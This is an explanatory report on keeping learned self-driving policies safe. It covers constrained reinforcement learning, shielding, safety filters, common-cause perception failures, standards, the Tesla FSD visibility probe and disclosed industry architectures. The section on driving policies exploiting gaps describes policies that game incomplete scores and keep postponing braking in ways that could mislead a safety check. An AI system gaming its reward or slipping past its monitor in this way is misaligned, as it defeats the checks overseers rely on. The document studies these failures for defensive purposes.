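Constrained reinforcement learning sets a budget for unsafe events and lets the training software work out the penalty. Let J_R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) its expected cost, such as crashes per trip, and d the budget. The aim is to maximise J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable price for each unit of cost:

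min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The software raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under.

In the earlier junction example, nosing out early gained 2 points and caused one extra crash in 10,000 crossings. Suppose the budget allows one such crash in 40,000 crossings. The best policy within that budget noses out at a quarter of the crossings. Training adjusts λ until it settles around 20,000 points per crash, so nobody has to guess the right penalty. The policy still uses the whole budget, because it earns more points by nosing out more often.

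An average also does not show how the breaches are distributed. Suppose the cost is how far a car intrudes on its required gap, and the budget is an average of 5 centimetres per trip. A car that comes 5 centimetres too close on every trip meets the budget, but so does one that keeps its distance on 99 trips and comes 5 metres too close on the hundredth, which could mean a collision. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects expected-cost budgets for safety-critical systems for this reason. Some variants limit the expected cost at each moment or focus on the worst outcomes, but they still generally permit individual failures.

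The practical gains can also be small. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a Lagrangian method was only marginally better than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combined a cost budget with a safety layer. The combined system had fewer collisions than the methods it was compared with, but it still had some.

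### Learning a rule-based scorer's verdicts

A rule-based scorer works best when it has the exact position of everything in the scene, which recorded data provides. In *Hydra-MDP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) used such a scorer on recorded data to train an end-to-end system at Nvidia. They condensed 700,000 recorded trajectories into a fixed set of up to 8,192, each four seconds long. For every training scene, a simulator scored each trajectory in the set for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The network learned to predict these scores from camera and lidar data, and also learned which trajectories resembled the human driver's. Researchers call this kind of training distillation.

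When driving, the model chooses the trajectory with the best weighted combination of predicted scores, so the rules have become soft constraints. For example, one trajectory might have a 99% predicted chance of avoiding a collision and a progress score of 0.4, while another has a 90% chance and a progress score of 0.8. If both have perfect scores for comfort and time to collision, and their remaining scores are equal, the model picks the second for any weights within the typical ranges Li and colleagues give.

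Distillation worked better than applying rules afterwards. On the NAVSIM driving benchmark, a comparable model without distillation scored 79.7. Its score rose only to 79.9 when a rule-based cost function chose among its trajectories, because the rules relied on the model's imperfect perception. Using distillation instead raised the score to 82.6. A larger version that combined three models scored 91.0 and won a 2024 competition. NVIDIA's *End-to-End Driving at Scale with Hydra-MDP* credits the method with "a robust sense of safety", but even the winning version left the drivable area in about 1.8% of test scenes.

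More recent systems also learn from such scorers. *RAPiD* (2026) uses one to train a critic, a network that estimates how good a trajectory is. The critic then helps choose the car's trajectory during driving.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

In an influential early experiment at Waymo, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco and trained the policy to maximise:

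expected total reward + w × average log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The weight w determines how much imitation counts. Because the policy could learn ordinary driving from the recordings, the reward covered only safety. It was zero while the car stayed at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and became negative as the car got closer.

The researchers tested the policies in ten-second simulated scenes and counted a failure if the car hit something or left the road. These are the results for policies trained on the 10% of scenes that a separate model rated as most likely to lead to a collision or near miss:

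| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined method had 38% fewer failures in the hardest scenes than the better imitation method, but slightly more failures across all scenes. It also covered less distance, since the reward didn't include progress. Adding a small progress reward largely fixed this without making the policy much less safe. A large one increased failures.

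Some of the failures came from the simulation. Other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so in 15 of the 40 failures examined for the combined method, another vehicle drove into the car after it had departed from the recording. Others came from gaps in the reward, which didn't cover traffic lights. The policy had learned to stop at red lights only by imitation, and it occasionally ran them.

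Lu and colleagues considered their method compatible with a rule-based fallback layer and suggested that future work enforce safety as an explicit constraint. They did not present training as a replacement for hard constraints.

### Training with the safety layer switched on

Another method, often called shielding, keeps a safety layer active during training. Whenever the layer intervenes, the simulator carries out the corrected action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), among others, for this approach. Most experiments use simple robots or games. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, claims the first use of shielding to avoid collisions in realistic driving simulators.

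The immediate benefit is much safer training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without a shield in a simple grid world earned a reasonable reward but breached its limits throughout training, while shielded agents had few breaches.

But the policy never learns what its unsafe proposals would have caused. In the earlier control barrier example, the layer replaced an acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 1.8 m/s², and it would have replaced an acceleration of 3 m/s² with the same braking. Both proposals therefore earn the same reward, and training gives the policy no reason to prefer the milder one. Cao and colleagues warn that this ambiguity also makes it harder for the critic to learn which actions are good.

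Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Such a filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so training can still find the best one. In their experiments with a simulated wheeled robot, policies trained with approximate filters performed as well as unfiltered ones or better, and one of the filters prevented every safety breach during training.

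This guarantee covers the policy and filter together. The policy can keep proposing unsafe actions forever, provided the filter keeps correcting them.

### Removing or changing the layer

Developers can discourage this reliance by penalising interventions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) subtracts from the policy's reward α times the squared difference between the action it proposed and the corrected action. If α is 0.1, replacing an acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 1.8 m/s² lowers the reward by 0.1 × 2.8², or about 0.8. The policy can then learn from an intervention even though the layer prevented the accident.

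They tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly meant breaking a limit. They then tested the trained policies with and without the layer. The highest possible score was 250, and the scores below exclude penalties.

| Training | Score with the layer | Score without the layer |
|---|---|---|
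| No layer, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No layer, best penalty for breaches | 210 | 222 |
| Layer, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Layer, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Layer, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Layer, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

During training, the safety layer cut the share of steps with a breach from 83% to 0.2%. Policies trained with the layer and a small penalty could hardly fly without it. Raising the penalty, α, to 10 removed this dependence on average, although scores without the layer varied widely. It lowered the score with the layer by less than 2%. Every policy still breached limits without the layer, including those that flew well, and higher penalties only reduced the number of breaches.

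The experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is trained with the layer but without an intervention penalty, and the layer is then removed. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) offers a hint, since a shielded agent behaved riskily in a lane-keeping task. The paper suggests the agent was using the shield as a "crutch", but this is an interpretation of the result.

Adding a safety layer after training can cause problems too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to race past each other without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Adding a safety layer to finished policies increased the share of games without a safety breach by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7 points. In an attacker-defender version of the game, policies from three of the four training methods won less often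 with the layer, and one method's win rate dropped from 68% to 46%. The policies kept proposing unsafe moves, and the constant corrections disrupted their play.

Policies trained with the layer won about 77% of their games in both versions. But they still breached safety limits in 10% to 12% of games, because the layer was itself a learned approximation. These results may help explain why SafetyNet's car became more passive when a rule-based layer corrected a policy trained without it, though the cautious rules could also have caused this.

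A policy may also need time to adapt if its safety layer changes. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward dropped when the shield was updated during training, then recovered as the policy adapted. A car's policy wouldn't recover this way if developers updated only the safety layer without training the policy further.

### Blending the policy with its fallback

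Cao and colleagues avoid an abrupt switch by mixing the two commands:

action = (1 − s) × policy's action + s × fallback's action

The fallback's share *s* rises from 0 when the system is well inside its envelope to 1 at the edge. If *m* is the fraction of the safety margin that remains, then s = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1), where *p* determines how late the fallback takes over.

Suppose a car's policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and its fallback would brake at 8 m/s². With p at 3 and half the margin left, the fallback's share of the mixture is 18%, so the car brakes at about 0.6 m/s². With a tenth of the margin left, it brakes at 5.5 m/s². Because the mixture depends partly on the policy's proposal, the policy can learn from the result until the fallback takes over completely.

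The method had no safety breaches in four simulated tasks: balancing a pole, controlling blood glucose, flying a drone and steering a four-legged robot. An abrupt switch prevented almost all breaches in three of the tasks, but in the drone task it allowed an average of 50, and the policy learned to fly much less well. None of the tasks involved driving.

Training adjusts *p* as well as the policy, within limits set by the designers, and this could be a concern in a car. When the task conflicted more with the fallback's objective, *p* rose, so the fallback intervened later. In the car example, raising *p* from 3 to 6 would mean the car was still accelerating with half its margin gone. The fallback keeps full control at the edge, but the learned part of the system can influence how close the car gets to it.

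### Do driving policies exploit gaps?

There is good evidence that optimising a driving score can make unscored behaviour worse. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined a NAVSIM score that gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They constructed 42 pairs of trajectories alike in the scored respects. The wrong-way versions travelled an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet their scores differed from the others by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

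Trained planners showed a similar weakness. Reinforcement learning raised the score of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, while its separate score for driving in the correct direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. The direction score may have fallen because the first score didn't penalise driving the wrong way, so the result doesn't show that the planner gained points by doing so. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so optimising an incomplete score doesn't always make direction worse.

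Some of the gains also depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. With a simulated controller that smoothed the motion, the planner Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 of 288 scenes before reinforcement learning and in 27 after it. When the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the number rose from 26 before to 111 after. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the smoothing had masked erratic plans, but they did not isolate the cause.

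In an earlier run without the controller, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans included slowing down. But in 196 of 287 scenes, each new plan set a higher speed than the previous one had predicted for the same moment, so Qwen-Drive kept postponing the slowdown. The experiment had no safety layer, but it suggests that one could be misled if it approves each plan because it includes braking later on. A predictive safety filter is less vulnerable because it checks that the car could still stop safely after the next step.

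Developers already try to close such gaps. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a score that checks a trajectory only at 3 and 5 seconds, so a policy could swerve in between without losing points. To prevent this, its training reward checks every second from 1 to 5. The extra checks were a precaution, not a response to a policy observed exploiting the gap. The standard NAVSIM collision score has another potential gap, because hitting a stationary object earns 0.5 instead of 0. If *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* uses that definition, such a crash would not cancel the trajectory's reward.

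These findings concern scores, and extending them to safety layers is still conjecture. A policy trained with a layer earns rewards for whatever the layer lets through. If the layer has no rule about distance from the centre line, and driving close to the line saves time, training could push the policy to drive there. SafetyNet failed near a dividing line, but its policy had learned by imitation and hadn't trained against the layer, so its failure isn't an example of this. The drone results show reliance on a layer, which is different from learning to get unsafe actions past it.

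### Can training replace separate limits?

The best argument for relying on training is that a policy can learn to handle situations that simple rules handle badly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that a rule-based planner drove safely in routine traffic but often got stuck when it had to negotiate with other drivers. A planner trained by reinforcement learning reached its goal more often in those situations. Hydra-MDP's results show that rules add little if they depend on poor perception. A policy that rarely proposes anything unsafe also avoids the disruption that interventions cause.

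These results show lower breach rates, but the policies can still cross the limits. Even Waymo's combined method failed in 2.59% of the hardest scenes, and the drone policies that no longer depended on their safety layer still breached limits without it. A much better policy might have no failures in testing, but it would have to pass about 3 million independent test scenes before we could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a million. That result would apply only to the version tested and to similar scenes, whereas a safety layer's guarantee applies to any policy as long as the guarantee's assumptions hold.

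Training still matters when a policy has a safety layer, because real layers miss some dangerous actions. Suppose a policy proposes something dangerous once every 1,000 miles and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a dangerous action gets through once every million miles. A policy that has come to rely on the layer might make such proposals 100 times as often, so that one gets through every 10,000 miles.

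## Can the safety layer share the policy's mistakes?

A safety layer adds the most protection when it and the policy fail at different times. In a common-cause failure, a single error makes both fail. For example, the perception software might not detect a pedestrian in dark clothing who steps into the road at night. If the safety layer checks the policy's trajectory against the same list of objects, it finds nothing in the way and approves the trajectory, so the car hits the pedestrian and the layer's log records no intervention.

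A missed object can mislead both the policy and the safety layer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also list "ghost" objects, wrong positions or speeds, and wrong meanings, such as misreading the colour of a traffic light.

Errors can also reinforce one another. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) found that a camera system's errors in the position and speed of tracked objects were correlated, because both estimates came from the same data. A following-distance rule uses both estimates. Suppose the car ahead is driving at 20 m/s, but the software places it 5 metres too far away and measures its speed as 22 m/s. If that car can brake at 8 m/s², the speed error adds 5.25 metres to its estimated stopping distance, so the rule overestimates the available room by more than 10 metres in total.

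### The arithmetic of a shared error

Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action once every 10,000 hours, and the check misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through once every 10 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour).

Suppose that 5% of the dangerous proposals stem from an error that the check shares, so it misses all of them. These get through 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. The other 95% add only about 10⁻⁷, so the total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, some fifty times the rate if the errors were independent. A fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take a dangerous action every four days instead of every 200.

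Improving the check hardly helps, because the improvement applies only to errors that the check doesn't share:

| Share of dangerous proposals that stem from a shared error | Hours per dangerous action, if the check misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Hours per dangerous action, if it misses 1 in 10,000 of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 5 million | 9.1 million |
| 1% | 910,000 | 990,000 |
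| 5% | 196,000 | 200,000 |
| 20% | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If the safety layer and the policy have 5% of errors in common, making the check ten times better lengthens the interval by only about 2%. Reducing the shared errors from 5% to 1% lengthens it more than fourfold.

These rates are invented, and the share of common errors is hard to measure on a real car. Perception failures also may not always be the main cause of accidents. In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the failure rate of the driving policy and its safety monitors after a correct detection affected accidents much more than perception failures did. But this result followed largely from the model's assumption that perception rarely fails, which would be wrong for a camera-only car in thick fog.

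### How similar are the errors of two networks?

One remedy is to give the check its own neural network. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested how independent the errors of separate networks are. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between the errors, and 1 means the networks always fail together.

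Pairs of networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training each network on separate images lowered the correlations to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the networks' structure or their random starting values made almost no difference.

If each network fails with a small probability *p*, the probability that both fail is approximately:

p_system ≈ ρp + p²

Suppose each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian about once in a million cases. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.6, both miss about 600 in a million, so the second network catches only about 40% of the pedestrians the first one misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises the joint rate to 11 in a million. As each network's miss rate *p* falls, the joint rate approaches ρ*p*, so the second network can reduce the failure rate by at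 most a factor of about 1/ρ, which is 100 when ρ is 0.01.

The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where the networks were most confident, but the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.45 on the most uncertain images. This is a problem for a monitor that relies on low confidence or disagreement between networks to detect mistakes.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation between their errors to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, to roughly imitate different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent.

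The exact correlations can't be carried over to cars, because the networks were tiny by current standards and some handwritten letters are hard for anyone to read, which makes any two readers fail together. Roads have their own hard cases, though, such as a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked van.

### Separate sensors, software and computers

Different kinds of sensor have fewer causes of failure in common than two networks processing the same image. Low sun can blind a camera while radar continues to measure distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on such differences when they argue that developers can test redundant sensing systems separately. They accept that fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but expect different mistakes, with the camera missing objects and the lidar detecting ones that aren't there.

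Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, are less confident about redundancy. They reviewed faults in cameras, lidar and radar and identified three types that can defeat it:

- **Software faults** can freeze or delay data before the car combines its sensors. At 20 m/s, a camera image that is 0.8 seconds old shows the road as it was 16 metres earlier.
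- **Calibration faults** shift what a sensor reports although the sensor appears healthy. If a lidar's assumed direction is wrong by 1 degree, a pedestrian 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to one side.
- **Combined faults** occur when damage and surroundings interact. A cracked lens may let in moisture, for example, and the condensation then scatters light in a way that resembles ordinary clutter in the scene.

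The dark clothing in the opening example can also be a problem for lidar, because dark materials may reflect too little laser light for the detector to pick up. The same coat could therefore hide the pedestrian from a camera and a lidar at once.

Counting sensors across the whole vehicle can also hide a gap in one direction. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) examined a sensor layout for Level 4 vehicles. The layout met every requirement for the vehicle as a whole but fell short in six cases when the study checked each direction separately. The worst case was measuring the relative speed of objects ahead in urban fog after the radar had failed.

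Under the original rules for what the car does after a fault, removing individual sensors from the design caused 292 additional shortfalls. That number fell to 73 when the car only had to reach a safe stop after any sensing fault, instead of continuing its trip. A car can tolerate less redundancy if it stops sooner, but the remaining sensors must still be good enough to stop it safely.

The check can also use a simpler method than the policy. To drive well, a policy needs to recognise a cyclist and predict where the cyclist will go, but an emergency check may only need to detect something solid in the way. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a redundant perception path that could work without AI, alongside monitors for dangerous behaviour and unusual inputs. It gives the example of telling a real car from a picture of one on a billboard. A check that measures distances can do this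 without recognising cars.

Simple detectors can mistake steam, spray and blowing leaves for solid obstacles. If the car brakes whenever either of two independent detectors reports an obstacle, it also brakes for both detectors' false alarms. If each raises one every 5,000 miles, the car would brake unnecessarily every 2,500 miles. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree would remove most of these false alarms, but the car would then fail to brake for a pedestrian in a blind spot shared by two of the detectors.

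Separate computers protect against hardware faults, such as a failed power supply or an overheated processor. The hypervisor that Nesti and colleagues used isolates software on one computer, so the policy and the safety layer still depend on the same machine. But two computers running the same network on the same images will make the same mistake.

### What does "hard" mean when a neural network is the judge?

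Some safety checks are themselves learned, including the AI-based validation layer in Waymo's driverless taxis. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reviews runtime monitors that use formulas, such as the RSS safe distance, and others that are trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs or predict that the driving model is about to fail. The paper's own monitor tests whether a model's trajectory matches the manoeuvre described in its written reasoning. This could catch a car that turns left after the model describes a right turn. It wouldn't help if the model wrote that the road was clear and then drove straight towards an undetected pedestrian, because the reasoning and the trajectory would agree.

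Learned checks are attractive for hazards that engineers can't easily put into a formula. A latent-space safety filter, for example, works directly from camera images. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A learned world model predicts how an action would change this state, and a value function estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure afterwards. If the estimate is at or below a set threshold, the filter replaces the policy's action with one from a separate safety policy.

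*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a user shows the filter a picture of what to avoid. The filter then treats states that resemble the picture as failures. The team set the threshold for resemblance using conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates a threshold from labelled examples. If developers have 99 examples of failure and accept missing 5% of failures, they rank the examples by resemblance score, highest first, and set the threshold at the 95th score. The filter should then identify at least 95% of failures among new examples drawn from the same source.

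This guarantee applies to the resemblance score, but the filter applies the threshold to the value function's output, which is another learned estimate. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the value function's errors are small. They tested the method on a simulated car and a robot arm sweeping objects from a table, not in real traffic.

A rule that blocks every action below a certain score is a hard constraint, so the policy can't outweigh it. But the rule reliably stops the car from hitting pedestrians only if the network gives a low score to every action that would hit one. If the network has learned to ignore a person in an unusual costume, the filter will apply the rule correctly and still let the car drive on.

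In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, published in September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues used calibration in tests of adaptive cruise control (ACC), which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. The safety rule was an exact formula that required the car to keep a gap of at least 3 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.5 seconds. The policies were frozen, meaning their training had finished and the filter couldn't change them.

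The researchers compared a simple model's predictions with what the simulated car did a tenth of a second later. They collected 500 prediction errors and used the 451st smallest as an extra safety margin, which should cover about 90% of future errors under similar conditions. An adaptive version enlarged the margin when recent predictions had been poor. They tested each filter in 2,400 simulated drives of up to 50 seconds, with 12 different controllers. Across the tests, they varied the slope and the car's weight and response to commands, while the vehicle ahead braked or repeatedly stopped and started.

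| Filter | Drives that always kept the required gap |
|---|---|
| Barrier function that assumes one set of vehicle properties | 74.4% |
| Fixed calibrated margin | 88.9% |
| Adaptive calibrated margin | 94.3% |
| Larger fixed margin | 95.3% |
| Barrier function that allows for eight sets of vehicle properties | 99.0% |

The failures were gaps that were too short, and no drive with any of these filters ended in a collision. Calibration helped, but the most reliable filter was a conventional one that made the car's action safe under all eight sets of assumptions. This filter had an advantage in the main comparison, because its eight sets included every combination of weight, slope and response tested there. In a separate test, the adaptive filter took 21% less time to run than the conventional one but kept fewer drives safe, 161 of 180 against 170.

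The statistical guarantee is much weaker than the results might suggest, because it covers single steps, averaged over situations, and not a whole drive. A 50-second drive has 500 steps, so with 90% coverage the error would be expected to exceed the margin about 50 times. Most such errors cause no harm, since the car isn't always at the limit. The guarantee also weakens if conditions differ from those in the calibration data, and it doesn't cover the adaptive updates. Most importantly for common-cause failure, the simulator gave the filter the true positions and speeds, so the study tested errors about how the car moves but not errors about what is on the road.

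### Tesla's cameras and the warning to the driver

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) shows how poor sensing can also weaken a warning. FSD is supervised driver assistance (Level 2), so the driver is supposed to catch its mistakes. It relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

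NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of this system in March 2026, numbered EA26002 and covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It followed a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024. NHTSA counted nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023, and planned to analyse six more recent incidents. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the regulator must complete this kind of analysis before it can seek a recall. Opening the analysis doesn't establish that the system has a defect.

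In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The warning system therefore relied on the same cameras to recognise the glare that hid the vehicle.

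A late alert gives the driver little chance of stopping in time. At 30 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 101 metres to stop, but an alert one second before impact comes when the obstacle is about 30 metres away. The driver's eyes also aren't fully independent of the cameras, since fog and low sun impair both. These conditions would affect radar much less.

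Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so the nine crashes don't give a reliable crash rate.

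NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for the training data, error counts and decision thresholds of two functions in the warning system, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that learned classifiers help to judge when the cameras are impaired. If so, their thresholds involve the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms as emergency braking. The request also asks what detection ability Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

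According to NHTSA's letter, an update in 2024 changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any tests of how this affected drivers, since a correct detection helps only if the driver notices the alert. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter doesn't give the document's conclusions. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply.

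NHTSA is concerned that the driver, who is the final check on a Level 2 system, may not have known that the car could no longer see properly. None of this shows that FSD's driving policy overrode a working safety check.

### How developers argue that two components are independent

Several standards each address part of the problem. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

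Developers can divide one demanding requirement between two redundant components, a method called decomposition. For example, two components developed to level B can together meet a level D requirement. The components must be sufficiently independent, so developers have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, clock or piece of software.

Missing a pedestrian in fog may not count as a malfunction, because the camera and the network can both be working as designed. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers such cases. Possenti and colleagues place most hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and the effects of weather under ISO 21448. A cracked lens with condensation behind it falls under both. A decomposition argument can therefore be correct about electronic faults even if the policy and the check miss the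 same hazards.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe two further documents. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. UL 4600 provides a structure for examining a safety case, an organised argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. They also cite Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires developers to state what could defeat their argument. One obvious threat to the claim that a safety layer catches the policy's errors would be that both use the same object list.

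#### Fault injection and proof

Developers can test whether the safety layer shares the policy's mistakes by deliberately corrupting data or disabling a component and seeing how the rest of the system responds, a method called fault injection. Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 fault routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. A tester could freeze the camera image just as a pedestrian steps out and see whether the policy, the safety layer or both fail to respond.

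The software handles the sensors separately and applies at most one fault to each frame, so a tester has to plan failures that affect several sensors at once. Possenti and colleagues haven't matched the severity of the simulated faults to measurements of damaged sensors. They recommend treating the results as evidence of what a system is sensitive to, not as failure rates.

Formal proof can establish that a safety layer follows its rules for every possible input, which testing can't do. It can also show that the policy has no way to write to the safety layer's memory. But a proof that the car keeps a safe distance from every listed object doesn't show that the list is complete. Two programs that provably exchange no data may also have both learned to overlook the same kind of pedestrian.

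#### Records of the check's decisions

Driving records can show how often a check is wrong, if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad treat the check as a classifier that either allows a proposal or intervenes. Analysts then have to establish what the right decision would have been. This is hard after an intervention, because a safe stop doesn't show that stopping was necessary. They have to simulate what would have happened if the check had not intervened.

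In one of Salako and Muhammad's invented examples, a check makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Its accuracy is 99.992%, but if only 20 of those decisions involved a real danger, it missed 10% of the dangers. A record that gives only the total number of errors would not show this. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious calculations from such incomplete records can dangerously overstate how reliable software is.

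Common-cause failures can be missing from the records. If analysts use the car's own object list to decide which situations were dangerous, a pedestrian the car never detected won't appear as a missed danger unless the car hits her. They need an independent check, such as people reviewing the video or a separate set of sensors.

#### The distance needed for statistical evidence

The same statistics apply to driving as to test scenes. After *n* kilometres without a fatal crash, a company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* fatal crashes per kilometre. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that human drivers in Germany cause at most one death per 250 million kilometres. Showing that driverless cars match that rate would take about 750 million kilometres without a death. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 437 million kilometres by June 2026.

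Gottschalk and colleagues argued that people would expect automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and that perception errors should cause no more than half of the remaining risk. Perception would then have to be 20 times safer, which requires 15 billion kilometres without a death caused by a perception error. *Connected Dependability Cage* cites a figure of 6.62 billion kilometres for validating motorway driving.

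If two redundant perception systems fail independently, each can be allowed to fail far more often than the combination, so developers can test each one over a much shorter distance. Gottschalk and colleagues' method reduces the 15 billion kilometres to about 520,000 for both systems together. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, the requirement rises to about 370 million kilometres.

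Developers would therefore have to prove that the correlation is almost zero. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, even if the errors were perfectly uncorrelated, proving this would take about 13.5 billion kilometres of data, nearly as much as testing the whole system directly.

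## Who has the final say in today's self-driving systems?

When a learned policy and a safety layer disagree, the one whose output reaches the brakes and steering has the final say. Autoware's code is public, so anyone can trace how commands get there. For commercial cars, outsiders mostly depend on what companies say in blog posts, product pages, regulatory filings and interviews, and they can rarely check these statements against the software in a particular car.

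### Five disclosed designs

Waymo's taxis are driverless (Level 4), and a separate validation layer checks their trajectories. NVIDIA supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which a person must supervise. NVIDIA markets this software as "Level 2++", which is still Level 2 in SAE's terms. An NVIDIA product brief (2025) includes a diagram of how the software chooses a plan.

*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a single architecture that the carmaker GM wants to use for everything from basic driver assistance to driverless private cars. *No Handoffs, No Fumbles* (Ganguli and Saggu) describes PlusAI's software for driverless lorries. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* documents an open-source framework for developers to build on.

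| System | What proposes | What checks | Is the check learned? | What the check works from | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A generative model | A separate validation layer | At least partly | Includes signals from the model that generates the trajectories | Not described |
| NVIDIA, in the CLA | An end-to-end network | Guardrails and a parallel classical stack | Described as rule-based | The classical stack has its own perception software | A fallback plan |
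| GM (Agarwal) | A trajectory generator trained jointly with perception | Guardrails for physics, drivable space and safety margins | Described as analytical | Detected objects and a map, which the generator also uses | Not described |
| PlusAI (Ganguli and Saggu) | An end-to-end network that outputs several trajectories | A layer called Guardrails | Not described | Not described | Other trajectories may remain |
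| Autoware | Learned and rule-based planners | A safety gate, then a ranking | No, in the built-in checks | Includes a detailed road map | The best remaining trajectory |

### What replaces a rejected trajectory

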